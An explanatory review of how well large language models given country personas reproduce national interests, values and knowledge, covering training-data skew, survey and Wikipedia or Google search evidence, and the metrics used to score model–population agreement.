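# How well large language models represent what people in different countries find interesting and important

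## What it means for a model to represent a country

A *country persona* is an instruction to a large language model to answer as a person from a named country, or on that country's behalf. Researchers give models such instructions and compare the output with what people in the country do or say. They want to know whether a model told to answer for Argentina, India or France reproduces what distinguishes the people there, or gives much the same answers for every country.

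Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, told several models to represent the German cultural perspective and rank 16 subjects by how interesting Germans find them. They compared each ranking with 136 questions that people in Germany had posted on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site. The people asked most about society and culture, then news and media, then beauty and style. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, ranked politics first, then business and finance, then education.

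Both lists are *topic rankings*, which order subjects by how much interest a population, or a model answering for it, shows in them. The posted questions are a *behavioural record*, which is data on what people do rather than what they tell a survey. This record has only 136 questions spread over 16 subjects, so a handful more could reorder the human list. Still, the two lists have no subject in common in their top three, and the way developers build language models gives some reason to expect mismatches of this kind.

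### How training favours some countries

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. This procedure does not weight countries by population, so a country whose people publish a lot online shapes the model more than one whose people publish little.

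In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English and about 6% each were in Spanish and German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The English share has been even higher in training collections. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) puts it at roughly 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, both now old models. Much of that English seems to be American. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the content in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, while India came second with 3.4%. But a server's location is a poor guide to an author's nationality, since many foreign sites rent American servers. Nayeem and Rafiei also counted 1,813 pairs of American and British variants and found that the American form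 was more common in all six pretraining collections they audited. This evidence is indirect too, since a writer in Manila may well use American spelling.

People in poorer countries are less likely to be literate, to be online, or to publish where AI companies can collect their writing. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the training text as tilted towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations. These populations are psychologically unusual in that they tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority than most people.

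After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training*, the second stage, teaches it to follow them. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for producing answers that people prefer. The tilt now depends on who writes the examples and who rates the answers. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examined an Anthropic model whose raters were mainly North Americans with demographics roughly matching the US census. American usage also leads in all 21 public post-training datasets that Nayeem and Rafiei checked.

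Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a controlled test of how an uneven mix of opinions in post-training data affects a model's answers. They used American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in place of countries, and chose survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ. They post-trained three small open models on eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On questions that the training had covered, the models exaggerated the mix. When one group supplied 70% of the examples, its answers tended to make up more than 70% of the model's matching answers. The exaggeration shrank when the models reasoned before answering.

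If the same held for countries, a moderate majority of Americans among raters could lead to a large majority of American preferences in the output. That experiment did not test countries, though, and other results suggest that the direction of the effect varies. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training made Llama and Qwen models more likely to let personal preference override cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norms. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and saw no strong change in whose opinions their model's answers resembled. The evidence that pretraining text favours some countries is stronger than the evidence that post-training makes the imbalance worse.

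### Interests, importance, values and knowledge

A woman in São Paulo might spend an evening reading about a film star's divorce, then tell a pollster the next day that family matters most in life. She might also think divorce is acceptable and not know that Brazil legalised it in 1977.

Her reading shows an *interest*, something she pays attention to. Her answer to the pollster concerns *importance*, what she says matters. Her approval of divorce is a *value*. The date is *knowledge* about her country. Studies of how well models represent countries often fail to separate these four, although each needs its own measure. Behavioural records can measure interests, surveys can measure importance and values, and factual questions can test knowledge. A model could give the correct date and still be wrong about what Brazilians read, what they consider important or what they approve of.

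Models represent facts about some countries better than others. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reports that models represented topics specific to the United States better than topics specific to any other country tested. For five of eight countries, they also represented information from English-language sources better than information from local-language sources. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which models made more errors about poorer countries and recalled American events better than French or Brazilian ones. A model that lacks facts about a country will probably also misjudge its people's interests, but how well it represents those interests has to be measured separately.

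Most published comparisons concern values, largely because the *World Values Survey* (WVS), a repeated survey of beliefs and values in around a hundred countries, provides a good benchmark. No equally broad and consistent dataset exists for curiosity. A good score on the WVS is therefore only weak evidence that a model can identify what Germans look up. When asked what interests Germans, GPT-5 may even have listed roughly what they would *say* matters instead.

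Researchers are similarly unclear about what they are asking the model to do. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, distinguish three tasks: adapting to a user from a country, answering as a person from that country, and predicting what such a person would answer. If the question is whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive, the answer should be yes whether she asks about herself, the model answers as her, or a third party asks about her. On questions of value, the answer can depend on the task. A model that learns its user is Egyptian has no obvious reason to change its answer on whether men make better political leaders, but a model playing an Egyptian or predicting an Egyptian's reply does. The wording considerably changed the answers of all four models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.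 The instruction in the German case mixes two of these tasks, since it tells the model both to represent Germany and to judge what people there typically find interesting.

### Why the country is a crude unit

Countries are convenient units for this research because survey organisations draw national samples and websites often sort their users by country. But a national average hides disagreement within the country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. One of their examples shows how badly a model can misrepresent opinion within a country. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 42% of Russians said it is and about 31% said it is not. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model assigned 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", and its explanation cited traditional family values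 and Orthodox Christianity.

This example shows two errors. *Stereotyping* means giving a country the traits it is reputed to have, whether or not its people show them. *Flattening* means showing smaller differences, between populations or within one, than really exist, and here the largest group of Russians was almost absent from the model's answers. Yet the model's answers also differed between the two countries, although Americans called such sex unacceptable about as often as Russians did.

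Cultures and languages also cross borders. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and English are each used in several countries whose values differ, so asking a question in Spanish does not specify whether a model should answer for Mexico or Spain. Populations also change over time, so a description that was accurate for a country twenty years ago may not be accurate now.

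### The early survey comparisons

The modern line of research began in 2023, when several teams asked language models questions from global surveys. Durmus and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international polls. When no country was named, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The answers also varied less than people's did. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Naming a country such as China or Russia moved the model's answers towards those of people there, but translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have that effect.

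Atari and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 WVS respondents in 65 nations, sampling 1,000 answers from the model for each question. For each nation, they measured how similar the model's pattern of answers was to the human one. This similarity tended to fall as the nation's *cultural distance* from the United States rose. Cultural distance measures how much two countries' survey answers differ. Across the 49 nations with a known distance, the correlation was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

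Tao and colleagues released their study in late 2023 and later extended it to GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. They used ten survey questions that political scientists combine into a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and participation. All five OpenAI models they tested landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

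They then told the models to answer as a person from each of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance from the survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers improved for 71% of the countries. Jordan's distance dropped to 0.36. Finland's rose to 2.43, because the model's default answers already resembled Finnish ones and telling it to answer as a Finn moved them further away. Which country's answers a model resembles by default is therefore a separate question from how accurately it answers for a named country.

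These early findings are about models that developers have since replaced, but newer models still lean the same way by default. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping with twelve models, some of them Chinese, the most recent of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten gave enough answers to be placed, and all ten fell in the self-expression half of the map. Their exact positions are less reliable, because changing only the tone of the instruction moved one model by 2.4 map units, about as far as real countries are from one another.

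Newer models seem more accurate when the prompt names a country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 40 countries. Its map has a different scale from the earlier one, with the average country 0.40 units from the centre. The models' average error was 0.49 to 0.62 units without a country name and 0.15 to 0.24 with one. The remaining errors do not simply grow with distance from the West. The models placed Iran most accurately, while Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries they placed least accurately. Their answers were also somewhat dated, best matching a survey round that was, on average, between 4.5 and 7 years older than the latest one.

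### Who relies on country personas, and what an error costs

Social scientists have proposed using models as "silicon samples", cheap substitutes for human respondents. Wedgwood and colleagues list simulated population surveys, focus groups and A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a product) among the uses of personas, which extends the practice to market research and product design. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, developers use measurements of a model's cultural leanings to audit for fairness, and policymakers use them to judge whether AI is making cultures more alike.

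How much an error matters depends on how the model is used. A publisher who used GPT-5's topic ranking to plan a German magazine would pay for politics and business coverage and might drop the beauty pages, even though beauty was the third most popular subject among the people who posted questions. The publisher probably wouldn't notice the mistake, because someone who consults a persona usually has no human data to check it against. A pollster who relied on the 2023 model's answer about Russia would have reported near-agreement on a question that divides the country.

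Users can be harmed even when they don't ask a model to adopt a persona. Tao and colleagues suggest that people who use a model to help write emails and posts may come across as more trusting of others, or more supportive of gender equality, than they are, and that coworkers could take this as a sign that they don't fit in. They did not measure how often this happens.

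## What searches and page views show about national interests

The more people's interests differ between countries, the more serious it is for a model to give every country the same answer. Wikipedia page views and Google searches suggest that interests differ most over particular people, places and events, and less over broad subjects such as science or entertainment.

### What people read on Wikipedia

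The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily counts of how often people in each country open each Wikipedia article. *Preliminary results of Wikipedia readership research* (Green, 2026) used the counts for October 2025 to compare readers around the world. For each country, Green combined the month's page views from all language editions, drew up to 2,500 of them at random and looked up the article viewed. An article with twice as many views was therefore twice as likely to come up.

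Machine-learning models then linked each article to countries and to five overlapping topics: culture, geography, history and society, media, and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Green grouped the countries into world regions. An article about a Kenyan physicist, for example, would count towards both STEM and Kenya's region. When combining countries, Green weighted each by its number of internet users so that small countries with avid readers would not dominate.

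To compare a region with the world, Green divided the region's share of views by the world's share and took the base-2 logarithm. A score of 0 means the shares are equal, and a score of 1 means the region's share is double the world's. Readers strongly favoured articles about their own region, while the five topic areas took up fairly similar shares of reading everywhere. Green suggests that readers may prefer subjects tied to a local identity, or that search engines may rank local articles higher.

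Part of this contrast comes from how the score is calculated. A topic with 40% of the world's views cannot exceed 100% of views anywhere, which caps its score at about 1.3, while a region with 1% of the world's views could score above 6. Because the regions are larger than countries, a Peruvian who reads about Argentina counts as reading locally, so the result doesn't show that Peruvians favour Peru. Green calls the findings preliminary, since they rest on one month.

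### The same professions, different names

Google searches show a similar pattern. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (Bhuiya, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's "Year in Search" lists of the most prominent and fastest-rising searches in each country. The data run from 2011 to 2025 and cover 52 countries in an average year. For every pair of countries, the paper measures the overlap between the people on their lists, first by profession and then by name. The overlap is the number of professions or names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one country searched for singers, athletes and politicians and another for singers, athletes and chefs, they would share two professions out of four, an overlap of 0.5.

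The average overlap between countries was 0.470 for professions and 0.040 for names. Some gap was inevitable, because there are only a handful of broad professions and thousands of famous people. For the same reason, countries look more alike in any topic ranking that uses broader labels. Bhuiya and colleagues describe the 0.470 overlap as strong convergence, but it is still some way from uniformity.

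Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) found in *GoogleTrendArchive* that sport made up more than half of the leading Google trends in most of the countries they examined, but cricket was prominent in India and American football dominated in the United States. Ranking sport first for both countries would be accurate but would miss this difference. A model could therefore score well on broad topics by giving every country much the same list, and a model that correctly identified which cricketers Indians follow would not score any higher.

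A model would also gain almost nothing by using a country's neighbours to guess how that country divides its attention among professions. Bhuiya and colleagues compared countries on this measure over the whole period and found an average similarity of 0.764 between countries in the same region, against 0.753 between countries in different regions. Belgium and Malaysia, at 0.888, were among the closest matches.

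### Where broad topics do differ

Some evidence suggests the opposite. Bhuiya and colleagues also sorted the questions on the lists, such as those beginning "how to" or "what is", into 29 categories. Politics and health were the largest worldwide, with about 12% each. They measured how much each place's mix of categories differed from the global mix using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical mixes and grows as they differ more. Europe scored 0.008 and Oceania 0.152, but single countries scored much higher, with South Korea at 1.183 and the United Arab Emirates at 0.735. Language learning's share of questions was 26.7 percentage points higher in South Korea than worldwide.

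These country scores are probably too high. The average country had roughly 26 lists of at most ten questions over 15 years, and samples this small produce chance differences that look real. South Korea is also one of the few countries where Google isn't the most popular search engine. Naver is more popular there, so South Korean Google users may not be typical of the country.

*Why the World Reads Wikipedia* (Lemmerich, Sáez-Trumper and colleagues, 2019) covers a larger sample, readers of the Spanish edition of Wikipedia in 24 countries. It used an algorithm to sort articles into 20 topics, then related what readers in each country viewed to the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. Readers in less developed countries viewed more articles on mathematics, physics and technology (a correlation of −0.75 with the index) and on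 medicine and biology (−0.71). Readers in more developed countries viewed more on media culture (0.71).

Interest in broad topics varies between countries that share a language, at least when there are 20 of them rather than five. The variation follows economic development, though, so it would help a model tell a poor Spanish-speaking country from Spain but not Germany from France.

The topics people write about on Wikipedia also vary by language. *Temporal patterns of preferences through Wikipedia editing in different languages* (2026) reports that history was the leading category in the Hungarian and Japanese editions, nature in the Russian and politics in the Vietnamese. But editors are volunteers, and their priorities may not match those of the far larger number of people who only read Wikipedia.

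### Why people read, and how they explore

A page view doesn't always reflect curiosity. In June 2017, Lemmerich and colleagues asked readers of 14 Wikipedia language editions why they were reading an article, how deeply they wanted to understand it and whether they already knew the topic. They received more than 210,000 responses. They compared respondents' activity with that of a random sample of readers to find which kinds of readers had responded less often, then gave those readers' answers extra weight.

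On average, 37% of respondents said the topic was important to them and they wanted to learn more, but the figure ranged from 21% in Dutch to 55% in Bengali. Work or school was a reason for 31% of readers in Spanish and 10% in English. In Hindi, 68% wanted an in-depth understanding, compared with 21% in German. Some of these gaps may reflect what people feel comfortable admitting, since browsing out of boredom might look worse in some societies than in others.

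Some of the interest in physics in less developed countries may come from homework, since readers there were more likely to be doing work or school assignments. The timing of the survey may have added to this effect, because it ran in late June, when schools in Spain had just closed for the summer and those in much of South America were still open.

People also differ in how they move from one subject to the next. *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership* (Zhou, Patankar and colleagues, 2024) studied 482,760 users of Wikipedia's mobile app, who read in 14 languages from 50 countries or territories. For each reader, the researchers drew a network of the articles visited, connected by the hyperlinks between them. A "hunter" looks for specific answers and visits closely linked articles, while a "busybody" picks up scattered bits of novelty and builds a looser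 network. The researchers also looked for a "dancer", who jumps between ideas that people usually keep apart, by measuring how much each new article differed in meaning from all the earlier ones.

Busybodies read more about culture than chance would predict in all 14 languages, and hunters read more about STEM than chance would predict in 12 of them. The researchers also averaged the networks within each of 74 combinations of country and language. Looser networks were more common where people had more education (a correlation of 0.60) and reported better moods (0.47), and less common where gender inequality was higher (−0.66).

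These correlations don't show that equality makes people read more widely. Zhou and colleagues point out that in unequal countries Wikipedia's readers may be disproportionately men, who tend towards the hunter style in other studies. The researchers also selected unusually active readers, to match the number of pages viewed by 149 laboratory volunteers who had browsed for 15 minutes a day over three weeks. Still, a topic ranking can't show differences in reading style, which language affected more than country did.

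### What "trending" measures

Google does not release its raw search logs, so researchers rely on the summaries it publishes. One of these, Trending Now, shows searches that are currently surging, but Google keeps only seven days of it. Urman and colleagues have saved it daily since 28 November 2024. The first release of their archive runs to 3 January 2026 and contains 7.6 million trend episodes from 125 countries.

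A search trends when its volume rises well above the level Google predicted, and the median trend lasts 3.3 hours. A pasta recipe that a million Italians look up every Sunday might never trend, because Google predicts those searches, while a goal in a minor football match might trend. The archive therefore records what surprised or excited people, which can be quite different from their steady interests.

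Urman and colleagues classified the top 50 search trends of 2025 in 20 countries and found that sport often accounted for 50% to 80% of them. In three of the six exceptions, people had more urgent concerns. Tsunami warnings were prominent in Japan, the release of hostages in Israel, and air raid alerts and power cuts in Ukraine. Search trends therefore mix topics people find interesting, such as cricket in India, with topics they urgently need to know about, such as power cuts in Ukraine.

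The archive also seems to support the view that attention is mostly local. Of the trends that Urman and colleagues analysed for geographic spread, 95.1% reached fewer than 20 countries and only 0.01% reached 100 or more. But the archive identifies a trend by its wording. It lists "real madrid vs barcelona" and "barcelona vs real madrid" separately and keeps searches in their original languages, so a match followed around the world can appear as dozens of local trends. The true share of local trends is probably lower.

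### Who and what the records leave out

These records leave out people who are offline. Weighting by internet users, as Green did, stops small countries from counting too much, but it cannot show what the offline majority in a poor country would read. Women are also under-represented among Wikipedia users, according to surveys that Zhou and colleagues cite.

Search data also depend on the platform. Google has more than 80% of the search market in most of the countries in the trend archive, but Yandex is more popular in Russia and Naver is more popular in South Korea. The archive has no data for China. Google can also change how it detects trends at any time. Urman and colleagues mention Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza cases from searches and became less accurate as the search engine and its users changed.

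Censorship and conflict distort search and page-view data in some of the countries where an independent check on a model would be most valuable. *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) excluded the Chinese, Russian, Persian and Ukrainian editions from its analysis of readership because of restricted access, embargoes and war.

People can only read articles that exist in a language they understand. In 2017, the English Wikipedia had 5.4 million articles and the Bengali one had about 51,000. Earlier research reviewed by Lemmerich and colleagues found that editors favour subjects from their own culture, so readers' preference for local articles may partly reflect which articles are available. Views of a language edition also don't necessarily represent a single country. About 77% of traffic to the German Wikipedia comes from Germany, but only about 40% of traffic to the English one comes from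 the United States. Readers switch between languages in roughly a fifth of reading sessions.

News can change what people in a country search for within a year. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, health's share of the questions in Google's annual lists rose by 12.7 percentage points worldwide. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the share for politics rose by 8.3 points in Europe and 2.5 in South America. A model that describes a country's usual interests well could seem inaccurate when compared with data from either year.

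Privacy rules remove some of the most useful detail. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (2023) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation applies differential privacy to its page-view counts by country. This method adds enough random noise that nobody can tell from the published figures whether a particular person read a particular article. The Foundation also withholds some articles and countries. The most detail is lost for rarely read pages, such as a biography of a provincial politician in a small country, but countries seem to differ most on local subjects like these.

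### Reading that has moved to AI

Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people have been able to satisfy some of their curiosity without leaving a record in search or page-view data. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output on the same subject with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers after the launch.

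In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the usual links, to all users in the United States. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived where the summaries were not yet standard. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. The effect on people who saw a summary was probably larger, since many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

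The losses in page views vary by subject, which matters more here than their overall size. Villa sampled 5,000 articles from those that Wikipedia's editors list as vital and tracked them in eight languages. Total views fell by 26% between 2016–2019 and the year to March 2026. Views of articles on mathematics, the physical sciences and technology fell by between 43% and 85%, while views of those on people and on geography fell by less than 10% in half of the languages. Villa thinks AI is probably the largest cause but also mentions social media, apps and changes to Google's search results.

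Recent page views therefore make people look less interested in science, and relatively more interested in celebrities and places, than older page views would. This distorts comparisons between countries less than comparisons over time, because topics declined in nearly the same order in all eight languages. Comparisons between countries are still affected, since the Spanish and Portuguese editions have lost more than half their views of these articles since January 2021 and the English edition has lost the least.

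Bots also distort page-view counts. The Wikimedia Foundation found that a surge of apparently human visits from Brazil in May 2025 came from bots, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. In the uncorrected figures, the pages the bots visited would have looked like Brazilian interests.

### No direct test of country personas

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of country personas with Google searches or Wikipedia page views. The closest comparison, by Borah and colleagues, used questions from Yahoo! Answers.

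Such a test would be feasible, since the Wikipedia counts and the trend archive are public. It would need to ask models for people, places and events as well as broad topics, because a model could get the topics right without knowing much about the country. It would also need to use several years of data, so that a single election or epidemic did not skew the result, and to tell the model which period to describe. For Russia and South Korea, researchers could add the search statistics that Yandex and Naver publish, as Urman and colleagues recommend for work with their archive.

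## How agreement between a model and a population is scored

Every comparison of a country persona with human data ends in a score, and several common scores give high marks to a model that answers identically for every country. An invented example shows how. Suppose that people in countries A and B divide their interest among four topics, and that a model gives the same split whichever country the prompt names:

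| | Family | Music | Business | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| People in B | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Model, for A or B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Each row is a *country profile*, the set of scores or shares describing one country across all topics. The model is exactly right about A but swaps music and business for B.

### Comparing rankings

*Spearman's rank correlation* compares the order of the topics and ignores their shares. For each topic, d is the difference between its place in the human ranking and its place in the model's. With n topics and no ties, the score is

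ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where Σ means the sum over all topics. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The model scores 1.0 for A. For B, music and business are each one place off, so Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

*Kendall's rank correlation* takes every possible pair of topics and counts the pairs that people and the model put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

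τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Four topics make six pairs. For A, all six agree, which gives 1.0. For B, five agree and one does not, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Borah and colleagues report both scores for their 16 topics.

Neither score reflects how strongly people prefer one topic to another. The model would get the same 0.8 and 0.67 whether people in B preferred business to music by 26% to 24% or by 39% to 11%. Swapping the first two topics also lowers both scores by the same amount as swapping the last two, although a magazine publisher would care much more about a mistake at the top of the list.

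### Comparing profiles

*Pearson correlation* uses the shares themselves. If x is the human share of a topic, y the model's share, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over all topics, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A score of 1 means that the model's shares rise and fall in exact proportion to the human shares. The model again scores 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. These match the Spearman scores only because the shares in this example are evenly spaced.

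Pearson correlation ignores the size of the differences. A model that gave A the nearly even split 28/26/24/22 would still score 1.0, although it would badly understate how much people there prefer family to pets. One very popular topic can also dominate the result.

*Cosine similarity* has the same form but doesn't subtract the averages:

cos = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

For B it is 2,900/3,000, or 0.97. A score of 1 means that the two profiles have the same proportions. Shares are never negative, so the score cannot fall below zero, and in practice it rarely comes close. Even A's profile in reverse, 10/20/30/40, would score 0.67 against the original. A model that gave every topic 25% would score 0.91 for both countries, so a cosine similarity of 0.9 may be a poor result.

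*Mean squared error* averages the squared differences between the two profiles:

MSE = Σ(x − y)² / n

A mean squared error of zero is a perfect match. With shares written as fractions, the model's error is 0 for A and (0.1² + 0.1²)/4 = 0.005 for B. This measure does penalise the nearly even split, which has an error of 0.008 for A. But mistakes about small topics barely raise the error. If 2% of a country's interest goes to chess and the model leaves chess out, the squared error for that topic is only 0.0004. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and mean squared error to compare what people consider important in their culture with what models mention when describing it.

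### Comparing the spread of answers

Survey questions produce a distribution, the share of people who chose each answer. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences between two distributions, p and q:

TV = ½ × Σ|p − q|

Total variation distance is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. For B it is 0.1, or 10% of people. The measure treats any two answers as equally different, so it suits topics or political parties, but not a scale that runs from "very interested" to "not at all interested".

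*Wasserstein distance* takes the order of the answers into account. For each answer, P is the share of people who chose it or any answer before it, and Q is the same running total for the model. The distance adds up the gaps between the running totals, as *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) writes it:

W = Σ|P − Q|

Suppose B's four shares were instead answers to "How interested are you in pets?", from "very" through "fairly" and "not very" to "not at all". The human running totals would be 40, 60, 90 and 100%, and the model's 40, 70, 90 and 100%. The Wasserstein distance would be 0.1, because a tenth of the model's answers are one step out of place. If people had answered 30/30/20/20, a tenth of the model's answers would have to move three steps, from "very" to "not at all". The total variation distance would still be 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.3. Dividing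 the Wasserstein distance by the number of steps between the first and last answers, here three, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance rather than Kullback–Leibler divergence because the latter ignores the order of answers. But Wasserstein distance needs a meaningful spacing between answers, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out. Researchers usually treat every step as equal, although moving from "not very" to "not at all" may be a bigger change in opinion than moving from "very" to "fairly".

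### Measuring the effect of naming a country

*Directional alignment* is how much closer to the human answers a model moves when the prompt names a country. Wedgwood and colleagues calculate it as

directional alignment = gap before naming the country − gap after naming it

where each gap is a distance between the model's answer and the human distribution. They use Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation distance for unordered ones. A positive score means that naming the country helped, and a negative score means that it moved the model further away.

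Suppose the model in the example gives every topic 25% when the prompt names no country. Its total variation distance from each country is 0.2. Naming the country reduces the distance to 0 for A and 0.1 for B, so directional alignment is +0.2 for A and +0.1 for B. Both scores are positive even though the model gives the same answer for both countries. Naming a country, whichever one it is, may have moved the model's answer towards what most people like.

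The starting point also limits the score. If the model had answered 40/30/20/10 before the prompt named a country, its perfect answer for A would score 0 because there would be nothing to improve. Wedgwood and colleagues found only small gains for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and suggest that these countries needed smaller and more selective adjustments.

They also collected one answer per question and compared it with a whole distribution, so even an ideal model would usually not match it exactly. If the model could name only one topic for A, its best choice would be family, and the total variation distance would still be 0.6.

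### The two directions of correlation

The model's average Spearman score in the example is 0.9 and its average Kendall score is 0.83. Both look excellent for a model that cannot tell the two countries apart. To see what they leave out, subtract the average profile of all countries from each country's profile. What remains is the *country-specific part*. The average human profile is 40/25/25/10, and the model's average is 40/30/20/10:

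| Difference from the average, in percentage points | Family | Music | Business | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in A | 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| People in B | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Model, for A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, for B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The country-specific part of the model's answers is zero. The model scored high because, like both countries, it ranks family first and pets last.

The scores of 1.0 and 0.8 come from correlating *across topics within one country*. They measure how well the model's answers reflect which topics are more popular than others in that country. Researchers can also correlate *across countries for one topic*, which measures how well the model's answers reflect where that topic is more popular. For music, people's shares are 30% in A and 20% in B, while the model's are 30% in both. Because the model's shares don't vary, the formula divides by zero and gives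 no score. Even if they did vary, two countries would be too few, since the score could only be exactly 1 or −1, and real studies need dozens of countries.

Only a correlation across countries, or a score on the country-specific part of the data, tests whether a model reproduces national differences. Borah and colleagues instead calculated the correlation across topics within each of 18 countries and averaged the results. A low average means the model misjudges what people are curious about, but a high one would not show that it can distinguish Italians from Indians.

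The same answers can score very differently depending on whether they are correlated across behaviours within a society or across societies for a given behaviour. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how appropriate people in 90 societies consider various everyday behaviours. The average correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 within societies but only 0.23 to 0.33 across them. A model can score well within every society just by rating laughing as more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, which doesn't require it to predict how societies differ.

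Pooling every combination of country and topic into a single correlation does not solve the problem. The pooled Pearson correlation in the example is also 0.9. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, reports a pooled correlation of 0.82 for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, on a survey of 30 European countries. When Wang correlated across countries for each question separately, the median correlation was 0.44. The survey's questions had answer scales of different lengths, so much of the pooled figure reflected differences between questions.

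A correlation across countries still ignores the size of national differences. Suppose that a better model gave 40/26/24/10 for A and 40/24/26/10 for B. Its country-specific parts would point in the right direction and correlate perfectly with the human ones, but they would be only a fifth as large. Dividing the standard deviation of the model's scores across countries by that of the human scores measures this flattening:

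spread ratio = SD of model / SD of people

Here the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of 1 means that the model's countries differ as much as the real ones, though they could still differ in the wrong direction. Eriksson and colleagues report spread ratios below 0.5 for all four models. Multiplying the spread ratio by the correlation gives the slope of a line that predicts the model's country-specific part from the human one. The slope is 1 when a model gets both the pattern and the size of national differences right, but it is also 1 when a model doubles their size and correlates with them at only 0.5, so readers need the correlation to interpret the slope.

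### What chance can produce

Four topics have 24 possible orders, and four of those score 0.8 or more against any given ranking. A model that ordered the topics at random would therefore have a one in six chance of scoring at least as well as the example's model did for B.

Chance affects scores less when there are more topics, but it still matters with 16. If the model's ranking is unrelated to the human one, Spearman scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of topics. For 16 topics, that is about 0.26. Chance alone would then produce a score above roughly 0.5 or below −0.5 about 5% of the time, or in about one of 18 countries.

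An average over many countries can be meaningful at a lower value than a single country's score. If the 18 scores were independent, an average of about 0.12 would be enough. They probably are not independent, because if a model gives similar lists for every country, the same good or bad luck affects all 18 scores. The threshold lies between 0.12 and 0.5, depending on how similar the lists are.

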